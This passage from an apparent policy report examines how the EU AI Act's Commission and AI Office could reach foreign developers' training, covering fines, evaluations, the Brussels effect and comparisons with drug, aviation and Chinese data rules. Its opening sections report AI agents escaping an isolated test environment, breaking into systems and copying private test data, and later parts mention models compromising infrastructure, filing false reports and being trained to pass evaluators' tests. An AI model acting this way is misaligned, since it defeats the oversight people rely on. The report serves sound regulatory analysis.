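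The Commission told Tech Policy Press that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from pre-training to retirement. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, a company that sells a systemic-risk model must find out whether the model could escape human control, and an escape during a test suggests that the company assessed the risk inadequately or did not act on its findings. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, also believes the EU has the necessary powers, though he says the AI Office needs more resources and political support.

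OpenAI's own account provides some of the best evidence for the Commission. The company missed warning signs in May. It already used software to monitor the models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in the July evaluations. It later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. In OpenAI's favour, it had tested the isolated environment beforehand, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. A careful assessment could miss such flaws, so the missed warnings and the lack of monitoring are better evidence of a legal breach than the escape itself.

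### The facts that could decide the case

Whether the exclusion for testing before release applies depends on which models were on the EU market during the July test. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available by 21 July. If it was already on the EU market on 8 July, the exclusion would not protect OpenAI's tests of that model. OpenAI could still argue that Sol played a minor part. OpenAI says the internal model carried out the main attack, while Sol agents repeated one of the steps and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

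Whether the Commission can regulate the internal model also depends on how that model relates to Sol. OpenAI (2026) described the internal model as a research prototype that it never intended to release, and later said the prototype was comparable in scale to Sol. If the two models came from the same pre-training run, the Commission could treat the prototype as part of the lifecycle of a model already on the market. If OpenAI trained the prototype separately, the Commission would probably have to make the harder case that the prototype's internal use was essential to a product sold in the EU.

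The same questions apply to Anthropic. Its research defence would be much weaker if the Claude model it tested, or a closely related one, was already on sale in the EU.

Chapter V of the Act applies to the model itself, which other companies can build into products without ChatGPT's instructions. This weakens another argument OpenAI might make, that its commercial products are much safer than the models in the test. OpenAI did find in a later evaluation that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

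The Commission has asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. Damage there would make it easier to show a risk to the EU market, but the Commission might not need proof of damage, since a company can fail to assess a serious risk even if the first accident happens elsewhere.

Timing could limit any fine. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened before the Commission's power to impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026, although the duties had applied for a year by then. The companies could object to fines for what they did before that date. The Commission would have an easier case against a failure that continued afterwards, such as not reporting an incident when required.

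Even if the Commission wins, withdrawing or recalling a model might achieve little, because OpenAI has already deactivated the internal prototype and never sold it. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab told Soares that providers can say they have fixed the problem or switched to another model. He wants regulators to clarify what they could require to prevent further incidents, such as restricting a model's internet access until the company has dealt with the safety problems. A binding requirement like that would directly change how a company runs its tests.

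## What can the EU do to a developer outside Europe?

A binding limit on how a company runs its tests would have to be enforceable against companies whose staff, computers and records are mostly in the United States or China. The Commission has five main tools for general-purpose models, which it would normally use in the order below. Only some of them can affect training.

| Tool | What it can reach in training | What it can do to EU sales |
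|---|---|---|
| Authorised representative (Article 54) | Records of how the developer trained the model | Without a representative, the developer can't lawfully start selling |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Records of data, rewards and tests | Nothing directly |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The trained model, including its parameters | Nothing directly |
| Measures (Article 93) | Changes to training, if milder remedies fail | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
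| Fines (Article 101) | Nothing directly, but they make the other duties costly to ignore | Nothing directly |

### A representative in the EU

Under Article 54, a developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before it places a general-purpose model on the market. Open-source models are exempt unless they have systemic risk. The representative must check that the developer has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other Chapter V duties. It must also keep a copy of the documentation for ten years and answer the AI Office's requests. If it has reason to think that the developer is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the Office why. In *The EU AI Act*, a September 2026 briefing, the law firm Slaughter and May notes that these duties go beyond receiving mail for the developer.

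The representative is within the AI Office's reach and keeps, in Europe, a description of how the model was trained. But it does not control the training, and it may be a specialist firm that knows only what its client tells it.

### The first requests for information

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that Chapter V requires, along with any other information it needs. It is the only one of the five tools that clearly covers the training data, the training objective and the internal tests. For example, the Commission could use it to obtain the scoring rules from a reinforcement learning run, but the company would not have to change them.

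The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Each was titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a partner at Prighter, which represents foreign developers in the EU. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that more than 30 companies had received requests, but it did not name them (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

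The questions fell into two groups. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said these included developers that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about:

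- cybersecurity and physical security, including how they stop people or AI from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

The Commission sent no request to some providers because it was already in close contact with them. The copyright questions were about training data, and the others were about testing and security. None of the questions Virkkunen described were about what developers reward in training.

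The Act does not distinguish between developers by nationality, but it is hard to establish how the Commission treated Chinese ones. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients of the Commission's information requests were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Several large Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Moonshot, are missing from the AI Accountability Lab's list of published summaries, so they fit Virkkunen's description of the companies she was pursuing. But the Commission has not confirmed that any of them received a request.

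If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the company risks a fine if it still doesn't answer, Euractiv reports. The Commission prefers to start informally, and its service desk calls technical compliance dialogues with developers "a first tool of choice". These meetings may get answers faster than a legal demand would, but outsiders can't see what the Commission asked for or what it accepted.

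### Evaluating a model from a distance

Article 92, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. In both cases the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Documents that a company volunteers may not count as information gathered under Article 91, which may help explain why the Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October after finding their voluntary documents inadequate.

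The Act mentions access through an interface or to source code. The detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let the European Commission also ask for the model's parameters, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and alter the system's state while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Without that rule, a company could log the AI Office's test questions and train its next model to pass them.

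This is strong access to a finished model, and it could expose faults that came from training. Evaluators could look for hidden behaviour in the parameters or run the model without its filters. But the regulation refers to the infrastructure that hosts the model, not to the computers that trained it. Article 92 also covers only general-purpose models, and the Act's definition of these excludes models used for research before release. So the Office would struggle to demand access to Cedar, the invented model that never leaves its Californian developer. It could still ask about internal tests, because Article 92 lets it open a "structured dialogue" on testing and safeguards before it requests access to a model.

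Neither Article 92 nor the regulation's chapter on evaluations lets officials enter a company's premises, in Europe or abroad, although a notified body assessing a biometric system under Annex VII can visit the place where the provider developed it. Other EU laws do allow inspections. According to the law firm Sorainen (2026), the Commission used a regulation on foreign subsidies to carry out an unannounced inspection in Ireland in December 2025, in its case against the online retailer Temu. Even with a similar power, EU officials could not search an office in San Francisco without American consent, so they have to rely on remote access instead.

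Getting access to a model can also be slow. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) put the wait at three months. Developers now release models so often that a newer one could replace the model before its evaluation begins.

### From mitigation to withdrawal

Article 93 is the only tool that could force a change in training. Under it, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. As the example of Alder's false reports showed, the Commission would have a weak case for dictating the reward used in training if a filter would be enough. It would have a stronger case for keeping Alder off the market until its developer fixed the problem, and the developer might then decide to retrain.

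Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including a temporary ban on offering the model. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and initial evidence of a breach. This power could matter if a model showed signs of escaping human control, since a normal case might take longer than the model stays in use.

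Others can prompt the Commission to act. According to the Future of Life Institute, national authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers, and companies building on a model can complain about the model's provider. The Scientific Panel can issue a formal alert by a simple majority, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act.

Withdrawal works best on a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can cut off European users. If anyone can download the model, the developer can take down its own copy and warn users, but it cannot retrieve the copies already on other people's computers. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models for download.

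### What a fine would cost

The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. The 3% figure takes over once turnover exceeds

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million.

The Commission can fine a developer for breaching the Act, failing to answer a request properly, refusing access to a model or ignoring a measure. Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for all four, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access. A lower maximum for refusals would reward a company for hiding a breach instead of admitting it.

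Christoph calculates that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion, which implies a turnover of more than €300 billion. The table compares Alphabet with two invented companies. The share of turnover that depends on selling AI in the EU is assumed to be 5% for Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, and 15% for each of the others.

| | Alphabet | Alder's developer | A small developer |
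|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover | €300 billion | €20 billion | €200 million |
| Maximum fine | €9 billion | €600 million | €15 million |
| Fine as a share of turnover | 3% | 3% | 7.5% |
| EU sales at stake each year | €15 billion | €3 billion | €30 million |

On the earlier assumptions, the computing for Alder's training run would cost about $40 million. If a dollar is worth a euro, the maximum fine for its developer is 15 times that, so retraining Alder would be much cheaper than paying the fine. But a run with 100 times as much computing would cost $4 billion at the same price, almost seven times the maximum fine. A company facing that cost might prefer to pay the fine if the breach were in the training and the Commission did not also threaten its sales.

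Losing the EU market would usually hurt more than a fine. Alder's developer would lose €3 billion in sales in the first year. If it kept 20% of sales as profit, the lost profit would be

0.2 × €3 billion = €600 million,

which equals the maximum fine. The loss would recur every year, although the developer could also use the freed computing power to serve customers elsewhere.

Actual fines may be far below the maximum. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which allows fines of up to 6% of turnover. Christoph notes that no early case under that law led to a fine in the first year. The Commission opened its case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. According to the implementing regulation on the Future of Life Institute's site, the Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose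 a fine under the AI Act, and its investigative steps interrupt that period. A company can't count on the case expiring, but it may release several generations of models before the case ends.

### Thirty-six evaluators and a whistleblower tool

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one person for each company that received a request in August. Earlier in the year, 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Both figures are well below the 100 people that the chairs of the Code's safety chapter wanted for the Office's safety unit alone. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

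The Office can add outside experts to an evaluation. They must be independent of the provider, and the Commission has to consider any contracts they have had with that provider or others over at least the previous 12 months. These rules protect the evaluation from bias but leave fewer experts to choose from, because many people who know how to test the most advanced models have worked for the companies that build them.

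The Office also depends on people inside the companies. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, as well as one for public complaints and one for companies that build on a model, as 高 (2026) describes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The whistleblower channel could be especially useful for overseeing training, because an engineer would know if the reward in use differed from the one in the documentation, and a customer couldn't tell this from the product. But an engineer in California who lost her job over a report would probably have to rely on American law for protection.

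### Evidence held abroad and trade secrets

The Commission depends heavily on developers to hand over evidence from abroad. It can fine a company for an incomplete answer, but only if it notices that something is missing. The Temu case suggests that getting evidence can be difficult even where the Commission can inspect. According to Sorainen, the Commission's preliminary view is that Temu failed to comply with several requests for information about its management, IT systems and business records.

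The rules on access do not exempt trade secrets from an evaluation, but the implementing regulation restricts whom the Commission may show confidential material to, and outside experts must keep it secret. Developers still have a reasonable concern about security, because parameters that cost billions to produce would be a target for spies, and each new copy must be protected too. Letting evaluators work on the company's own servers would reduce that risk.

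The Commission can enforce a fine against a company's assets in the EU. But American courts have traditionally refused to enforce foreign penalties, so a developer with no European assets or sales might not pay.

### Pressure from Washington and the option to leave

The Commission runs the EU's trade policy as well as the AI Office, so it both decides on fines and has to deal with any retaliation. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. After the fine against X that December, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. Neither episode concerned the AI Act, but a large fine on an American AI company could provoke a similar response. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether such threats had influenced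 the Commission, because it can give way by opening fewer cases or accepting weaker promises.

Developers can also delay a product in Europe or leave the market. Slaughter and May expects that the Act's broad scope could lead some providers to do this, partly because some compliance measures have to be built into the model and running a separate model for each region often takes too much computing power. A developer then has to choose between withholding its model from Europe and changing it worldwide, in which case EU law has affected training everywhere. If it withholds the model, the Act mostly stops applying to its later training, although the Commission could still pursue breaches from before the company left.

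The threat to leave is more credible from a company with few European customers. It also puts pressure on the EU, because European businesses would lose access to the company's models. The recruitment firm in Lyon, for example, might have to rebuild its tool on a weaker model.

### Would trade law allow rules on training?

The World Trade Organization (WTO) limits how far its members may use product rules to keep out imports. Its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers mandatory rules on the characteristics of products "or their related processes and production methods". Such rules must not discriminate against imports or restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as safety.

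The word "related" is hard to interpret. A rule on heating milk to kill bacteria clearly affects the milk, but a rule on protecting turtles from shrimp nets does not affect the shrimp. In 2014 the WTO's Appellate Body considered an EU ban on seal products with exceptions that depended on who had hunted the seals and why. It held that the ban did not lay down product characteristics, and declined to decide whether it laid down related production methods. Rules outside the agreement can still be lawful under general trade law. In 2001, for example, the Appellate Body accepted a revised American import ban designed to protect turtles.

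Training is more like the milk example than the shrimp example, because the data and rewards determine how a model behaves. The Act's data requirements for an AI component in an imported medical device would therefore probably count as rules on a related production method. The duty to respect copyright opt-outs is a harder case, because a model trained without one newspaper may behave the same as a model trained with it.

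But the agreement covers goods, and a model that customers use over the internet is more likely to be a service. A separate WTO treaty governs services, and a country's duties under it depend partly on which markets that country has agreed to open. The United States would also struggle to show discrimination, because the same duties apply to Mistral in France. Even a successful complaint might achieve little, because the Appellate Body stopped functioning in December 2019 and a losing government can block a ruling by appealing to it. A government that objects to the EU's rules on training is more likely to threaten tariffs.

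## Have foreign developers changed how they train?

EU law could change how foreign developers train their models even if regulators issue no orders or fines. If a developer finds it cheaper to build one model that meets EU rules than to build two, it may sell that model everywhere. At least one American developer has openly changed its models worldwide because of the Act, but the change did not involve training.

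### When one market's rules spread

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU exports its standards without needing treaties or other countries' cooperation. Companies that want European customers adapt to EU rules, and many then follow the same rules elsewhere to avoid the cost of complying with several regimes. Foreign governments sometimes copy the rules too. This happens under five conditions, as Bradford explained in *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), an interview:

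- the market is too large for global companies to give up
- its regulators have the capacity to write and enforce rules
- its politicians want strict rules
- the rules protect people who can't easily move away, such as consumers
- companies prefer one product or practice to separate versions for each market

Bradford thinks the last condition, "non-divisibility", explains the most. Sometimes a company can't treat markets separately, either for technical reasons or for legal ones (two global companies can't merge in only some countries, for example). In other cases a company could make two versions but would lose the savings of large-scale production.

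The cost of offering two versions of an AI system depends on when they diverge, a point Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) call the "fork" in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. A rule on training data can force an early fork, with separate data and a separate training run. Developers can fork later to comply with a rule on what users see. Tesla, for example, used a software update to limit its Autopilot driving system in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

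On the earlier figures, Alder's invented developer sells €17 billion a year outside the EU and keeps 20% of that, €3.4 billion, as profit. Suppose an EU rule requires a change in training that makes Alder less attractive to customers elsewhere. A second training run without the change would cost about €40 million in computing, so it would pay for itself within a year if the change would otherwise cut that profit by more than

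€40 million ÷ €3.4 billion ≈ 1.2%.

Based on computing costs alone, the company might well train two models. But if the training run were 100 times as large, the second model would cost €4 billion, more than a year's profit outside the EU, and a single model would make more sense. Testing and serving two models would add to the cost.

The company also has cheaper options, such as using the same pre-training run for all markets and varying only the later training, adding a filter for European users, or delaying its European launch. The Brussels effect therefore changes training only where these options would not satisfy the rule or would cost more than changing the model everywhere.

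Testing during training is harder to limit to the European market. While Alder is unfinished, it has no separate European version, so any extra testing that the Code of Practice prompts benefits customers everywhere. The Act could therefore have its strongest influence abroad on internal testing, which outsiders can barely observe.

### The predictions of 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote when the Act was still a draft without Chapter V, and they presented their forecasts as tentative. Most of the forecasts concerned high-risk systems, and they remain largely untested because the rules for those systems have been postponed.

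| EU requirement | Prediction in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality in high-risk systems | A worldwide effect is fairly likely, unless the rules demand local data | Too early to tell |
| Risk management in high-risk systems | Companies will often apply new procedures worldwide | Too early to tell |
| Documentation | Companies will probably share it outside the EU too | Developers publish their training-data summaries online for anyone to read |
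| Telling people that content is AI-generated | A modest chance of worldwide use | Anthropic is marking text worldwide |

They thought it plausible that legal duties on large general-purpose models would have a worldwide effect. They left open whether developers would have to change the underlying model or could comply through fine-tuning and filters. Chapter V of the EU AI Act has since imposed such duties, but developers can meet most of them without splitting off a separate EU version early in development.

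Other governments have copied the Act only in part. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* calls the overall record "mixed". South Korea has passed a law with similar risk tiers and Brazil has proposed one, while the US federal government, the United Kingdom and China have taken a lighter approach.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code in August 2025, according to Kroet (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States and Cohere from Canada. The list includes none of the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

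Meta refused to sign the Code, claiming that it restricts innovation, but in July 2026 it joined a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content, according to the European Commission. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it accepted the Code's rules on testing during training but not its rules on crawling websites, which affect training data most directly.

Signing the EU Code of Practice is weak evidence that a company changed anything. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that already did most of what the Code requires could therefore gain a lot by signing while changing little. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

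### Changes in data, behaviour and testing

The Act's effect on training data is hard to see. Signatories of the copyright chapter must respect website owners' opt-outs, but some may have done so already. The public summaries don't show whether the Act changed a developer's choices, because they list only the data it used. A better-documented change came from data protection law. In June 2024 Meta delayed training on Europeans' public posts and attributed the delay to a request from the Irish regulator. It went ahead the following year.

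OpenAI has changed an objective in its behaviour training by moving towards rewarding models for recognising impossible tasks. It presented the change as a response to the Hugging Face break-in. The Commission was in contact with OpenAI about its plans at the time, but that doesn't show that officials influenced them. The ban on AI-generated sexual images is too recent to show an effect.

Safety frameworks are the best place to look for changes in internal testing. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks its framework covers, two months after the Code made it one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. The timing is consistent with the Code having prompted the addition, but the company presented it as building on its own research. Anthropic introduced its Frontier Compliance Framework that December to prepare for a California law. A company can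 also write one document to satisfy several laws, in which case the document can't be attributed to any one of them.

Zhu compared versions of the frameworks and found that most changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, which is not what one would expect if the Code were making frameworks generally stricter. But the public versions don't fully show what companies do.

### A watermark for the whole world

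The clearest case of a foreign developer attributing a change to EU law concerns deployment, not training. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) states that the company is adding watermarks to comply with the Act.

The method adds the watermark while the model is writing, so the developer does not have to change the training data or the reward. When several next words would serve about equally well, a secret key and the preceding words determine the choice, instead of the usual random number. Anyone with the key can later check whether a passage fits the pattern, though short or heavily edited passages may not contain enough evidence.

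Anthropic is applying its text watermark globally because it lacks "a durable way to scope it by region", and may change this later. Slaughter and May suggests that the computing power needed to run regional models may also explain the decision. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) mentions similar plans at OpenAI.

This is a Brussels effect, but it didn't come about in the way Siegmann and Anderljung expected. They thought companies could cheaply limit disclosure to Europe, for instance by checking a user's internet address, and would extend it elsewhere mainly to protect their reputation. That may hold for a notice on a chatbot's screen, but a watermark is harder to confine to one region, partly because people can copy text generated outside Europe and publish it there.

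### Products that arrived late in Europe

Developers have also held products back from the EU, but the best-known cases involve other laws. In 2023 Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU about two months after its wider release, following questions from the Irish data protection regulator. Apple delayed AI features for iPhones in 2024 and blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. The same year, Meta withheld Llama models that process images, citing an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Press reports linked that decision to the use of Europeans' data in training.

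All three decisions came before the duties for general-purpose models applied. Slaughter and May expects the AI Act to cause delays too, but gives no example. A delay is also weak evidence that a company changed its training, because the company may eventually release the same model in Europe with more paperwork or an extra setting.

### Why Moonshot removed hacking data

Moonshot, a developer in Beijing, changed its training to make a model safer. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data before publishing the model's parameters. The Code lists filtering training data as an example of a safety mitigation, so someone who knew only about the Code and this change might credit EU law.

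*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's account of a change to how it trained the model. The company noticed that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued after the initial run. Moonshot traced this to security content in the general data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect by testing the model on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code the model chose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

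| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, comparison version with the hacking data | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The comparison version improved on K3 by 57.2 percentage points. Removing the data took away 9.5 of them:

9.5 ÷ 57.2 ≈ 17%.

The change in training therefore had a measurable effect but left most of the new hacking ability in place. The comparison also shows that a developer can afford two versions of the later training for research. Developers may also be able to afford separate versions for different markets, which would weaken the Brussels effect for any rule they can satisfy after pre-training.

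Moonshot said it made the change because it did not want downloadable models to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Neither AsiaOne nor Maier reports any mention of EU law. Moonshot has not signed the Code, and the AI Accountability Lab's list shows no training-data summary from it. A company worried mainly about the AI Act would probably have started with the summary, which takes far less work than changing the training data.

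Other governments may have had more influence. British and American government testers had jointly examined the earlier model (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. About a week before the release, China proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware. Moonshot must have chosen its training data before then, so the proposal could have influenced that choice only if the company knew it was coming.

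### How to separate the causes

The leading developers all face several pressures. American state laws require some of them to publish safety frameworks, business customers want secure products, copyright owners sue over training data, and the companies have their own policies. Two or more of these pressures can push a developer towards the same change.

A company's explanation for a change is useful evidence but can mislead. Slaughter and May reports that the text watermark angered some users, so Anthropic had an incentive to cite the law as the reason. Removing hacking data makes a company look responsible, so Moonshot had an incentive to present the removal as its own choice.

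Researchers could compare signatories of the Code with similar companies that refused. Suppose that signatories went from four tests per training run to nine after the Code appeared, while the others went from three to six. The difference between the two increases is

(9 − 4) − (6 − 3) = 2.

Two extra tests per run would then remain after allowing for pressures that affected both groups equally. But the companies chose whether to sign, and those already planning more tests had less to lose by signing. There are also too few large non-signatories to draw a firm conclusion.

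Another test is to compare models on either side of the EU's legal threshold. The EU presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's main safety law applies only above 10²⁶. Alder, at 3.6 × 10²⁵, falls between the two. If developers tested models in that range much more thoroughly than models just below 10²⁵, EU law would be a likely cause. The comparison would be less informative about the largest models, which exceed both thresholds.

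Dated internal records would be the best evidence. An engineer's note that the team dropped a dataset because of Article 53, or added a test at a point set by the Code, would link the law to a particular decision. The AI Office can demand such records, but it must keep confidential information secret. It would also need records from before the duties applied, to check whether the company had already planned the change.

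## How do other laws control the way a product is made?

Some laws reach further into production than the EU AI Act does. In the United States, it is illegal to sell a medicine made in a badly run factory, even if the medicine itself has no defect. Aviation authorities check how a manufacturer developed its software. China has set pass rates for AI training data, and California regulates large AI developers even before they sell a model.

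### When a sound medicine is illegal

Section 351 of the US Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* treats a drug as "adulterated" if its manufacturer did not follow current good manufacturing practice, and companies may not sell adulterated drugs. Good manufacturing practice covers raw materials, equipment, written procedures, staff training and laboratories. The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lets each company choose its own methods, but the word "current" means equipment that was good enough 20 years ago may not be good enough now.

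Testing the finished product can't replace these rules, as FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* explains. Tests destroy the tablets, so a company might check only 100 from a batch of 2 million. If 2,000 tablets in that batch (0.1%) were contaminated, the chance that a random sample would miss all of them is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%.

Tests of an AI model can miss a rare fault for the same reason.

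The FDA can ask a court to seize a company's drugs, or to order the company to fix its factory, without direct evidence that any drug is defective. It still usually advises patients to keep taking the medicine, because stopping could be more dangerous.

Section 374 of the U.S. Code, *Inspection*, lets FDA officials enter factories that make drugs for the American market. They cannot force entry to a factory in India or China, but since 2012 a drug has counted as adulterated if the factory's owner or operator delays, limits or refuses an inspection. The FDA keeps a list of foreign factories that have refused, and border officials can detain their drugs without examining them. A separate list covers factories that failed to meet good manufacturing practice. According to RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, the FDA issued 126 import alerts in the 2025 fiscal year,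 significantly more than the year before.

A foreign manufacturer lets inspectors in because it would otherwise lose its American sales. The EU AI Act gives developers a weaker incentive to grant access. A developer that refuses the AI Office access to a model risks a fine, but the refusal does not automatically make the model illegal to sell.

### How well foreign inspections work

The FDA carried out 1,248 drug quality inspections in the 2025 fiscal year, 546 of them abroad, according to its *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. About 2,580 foreign sites make medicines for Americans, so at that rate the FDA would inspect the average site about once every five years. The FDA chooses sites by risk, so some go much longer between inspections.

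FDA also relies on inspections by regulators it trusts. Its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* counts 393 of these in the same year, of which 368 were at sites in the EU and none were in China or India.

The FDA generally announced inspections of foreign drug factories up to 12 weeks ahead, while its inspections in the United States were almost always a surprise. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Official Highlights Foreign Drug Manufacturing Oversight Challenges Faced by FDA* summarises this finding from 2024 testimony by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Inspectors abroad also sometimes depended on translators supplied by the factory. GAO reported that by May 2024 the FDA was testing surprise visits and independent interpreters abroad.

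The results from 2025 suggest that advance warning of an inspection affects what inspectors find. Miller and Zeta's *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* gives the share of visits by the FDA's offices in India and China that were unannounced. The last column shows how often drug inspections found problems serious enough for the FDA to recommend official action.

| Location | Surprise visits, 2025 | Serious problems found, 2025 |
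|---|---|---|
| United States | Almost all | 21.6% |
| India | 47% | 17.9% |
| China | 19% | 8.0% |

Chinese factories may be better, or the FDA may have chosen riskier sites elsewhere. The two columns also don't cover exactly the same inspections. But we would expect this pattern if factories clean up before announced visits. When Miller and Zeta wrote, the share of surprise visits in the 2026 fiscal year had risen to 87% in India and 61% in China, which will allow a better test. If serious findings in China rise too, advance notice was probably letting factories hide problems.

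Inspectors are also scarce. GAO's *Overseeing Food and Drug Safety is Getting Harder at FDA* (2026) reports that the vacancy rate among drug inspectors rose from 9% in November 2021 to 16% in June 2024, and that a new inspector can take two to three years to train. The AI Office would face a similar delay if it tried to expand its team of 36 evaluators.

### Aircraft software and the cost of failure

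Aviation authorities approve an aircraft's design before anyone may fly it commercially. In the EU, the company that designs a large aircraft must normally hold an approval of its own, which shows that it has competent staff, sound procedures and independent internal checks. The United States has no exact equivalent, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can authorise a manufacturer's employees to do some of its approval work.

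For software, authorities in both places accept DO-178C, a standard that the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. The manufacturer first works out how a software failure would affect the aircraft. The worse the effect, the more development objectives the manufacturer must meet.

| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
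| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition must be shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision must go each way |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement must run |
| D | Minor | 26 | No rule |
| E | None | 0 | No rule |

Suppose a program deploys the spoilers, which help an aircraft brake, only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle. At Level A, the tests must include a case where both conditions hold, one where only the wheels condition fails, and one where only the throttle condition fails. The manufacturer must also trace each requirement through the design and the code to a test, and account for any code that serves no requirement.

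Aviation authorities regulate the process because tests alone could never provide enough evidence. They aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a given kind per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of flying.

This method suits software that people write to a specification. No engineer wrote a rule for each behaviour of a large language model, so a requirement cannot be traced to a particular parameter. The coverage tests are not meaningful either, because the program that runs the model mostly repeats the same multiplications. A single prompt can run nearly all of the code and still give almost no evidence of how the model will answer the next one.

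The EU's aviation regulator has started developing guidance on "learning assurance", which adds checks on data and training. The guidance is for components with a defined task, such as recognising a runway. A developer can specify what counts as a runway and the weather conditions in which the component must recognise one, but no comparable specification exists for everything people might ask a general-purpose model.

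Even for ordinary software, this kind of assurance mainly shows that a program meets its requirements, so it offers less protection when the requirements are wrong. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software largely worked as specified, but Boeing had underestimated the danger of the design. Boeing employees had also done much of the approval work for the FAA, which shows the risk of relying on developers to assess themselves.

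### China's pass rates for training data

China has set numerical criteria for acceptable training data, which Europe's standards committee has so far avoided doing. The criteria are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025 that took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public.

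The developer must sample each data source before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it must not use that source. It must then filter all its training data. An assessor checks the data and the model against these figures:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
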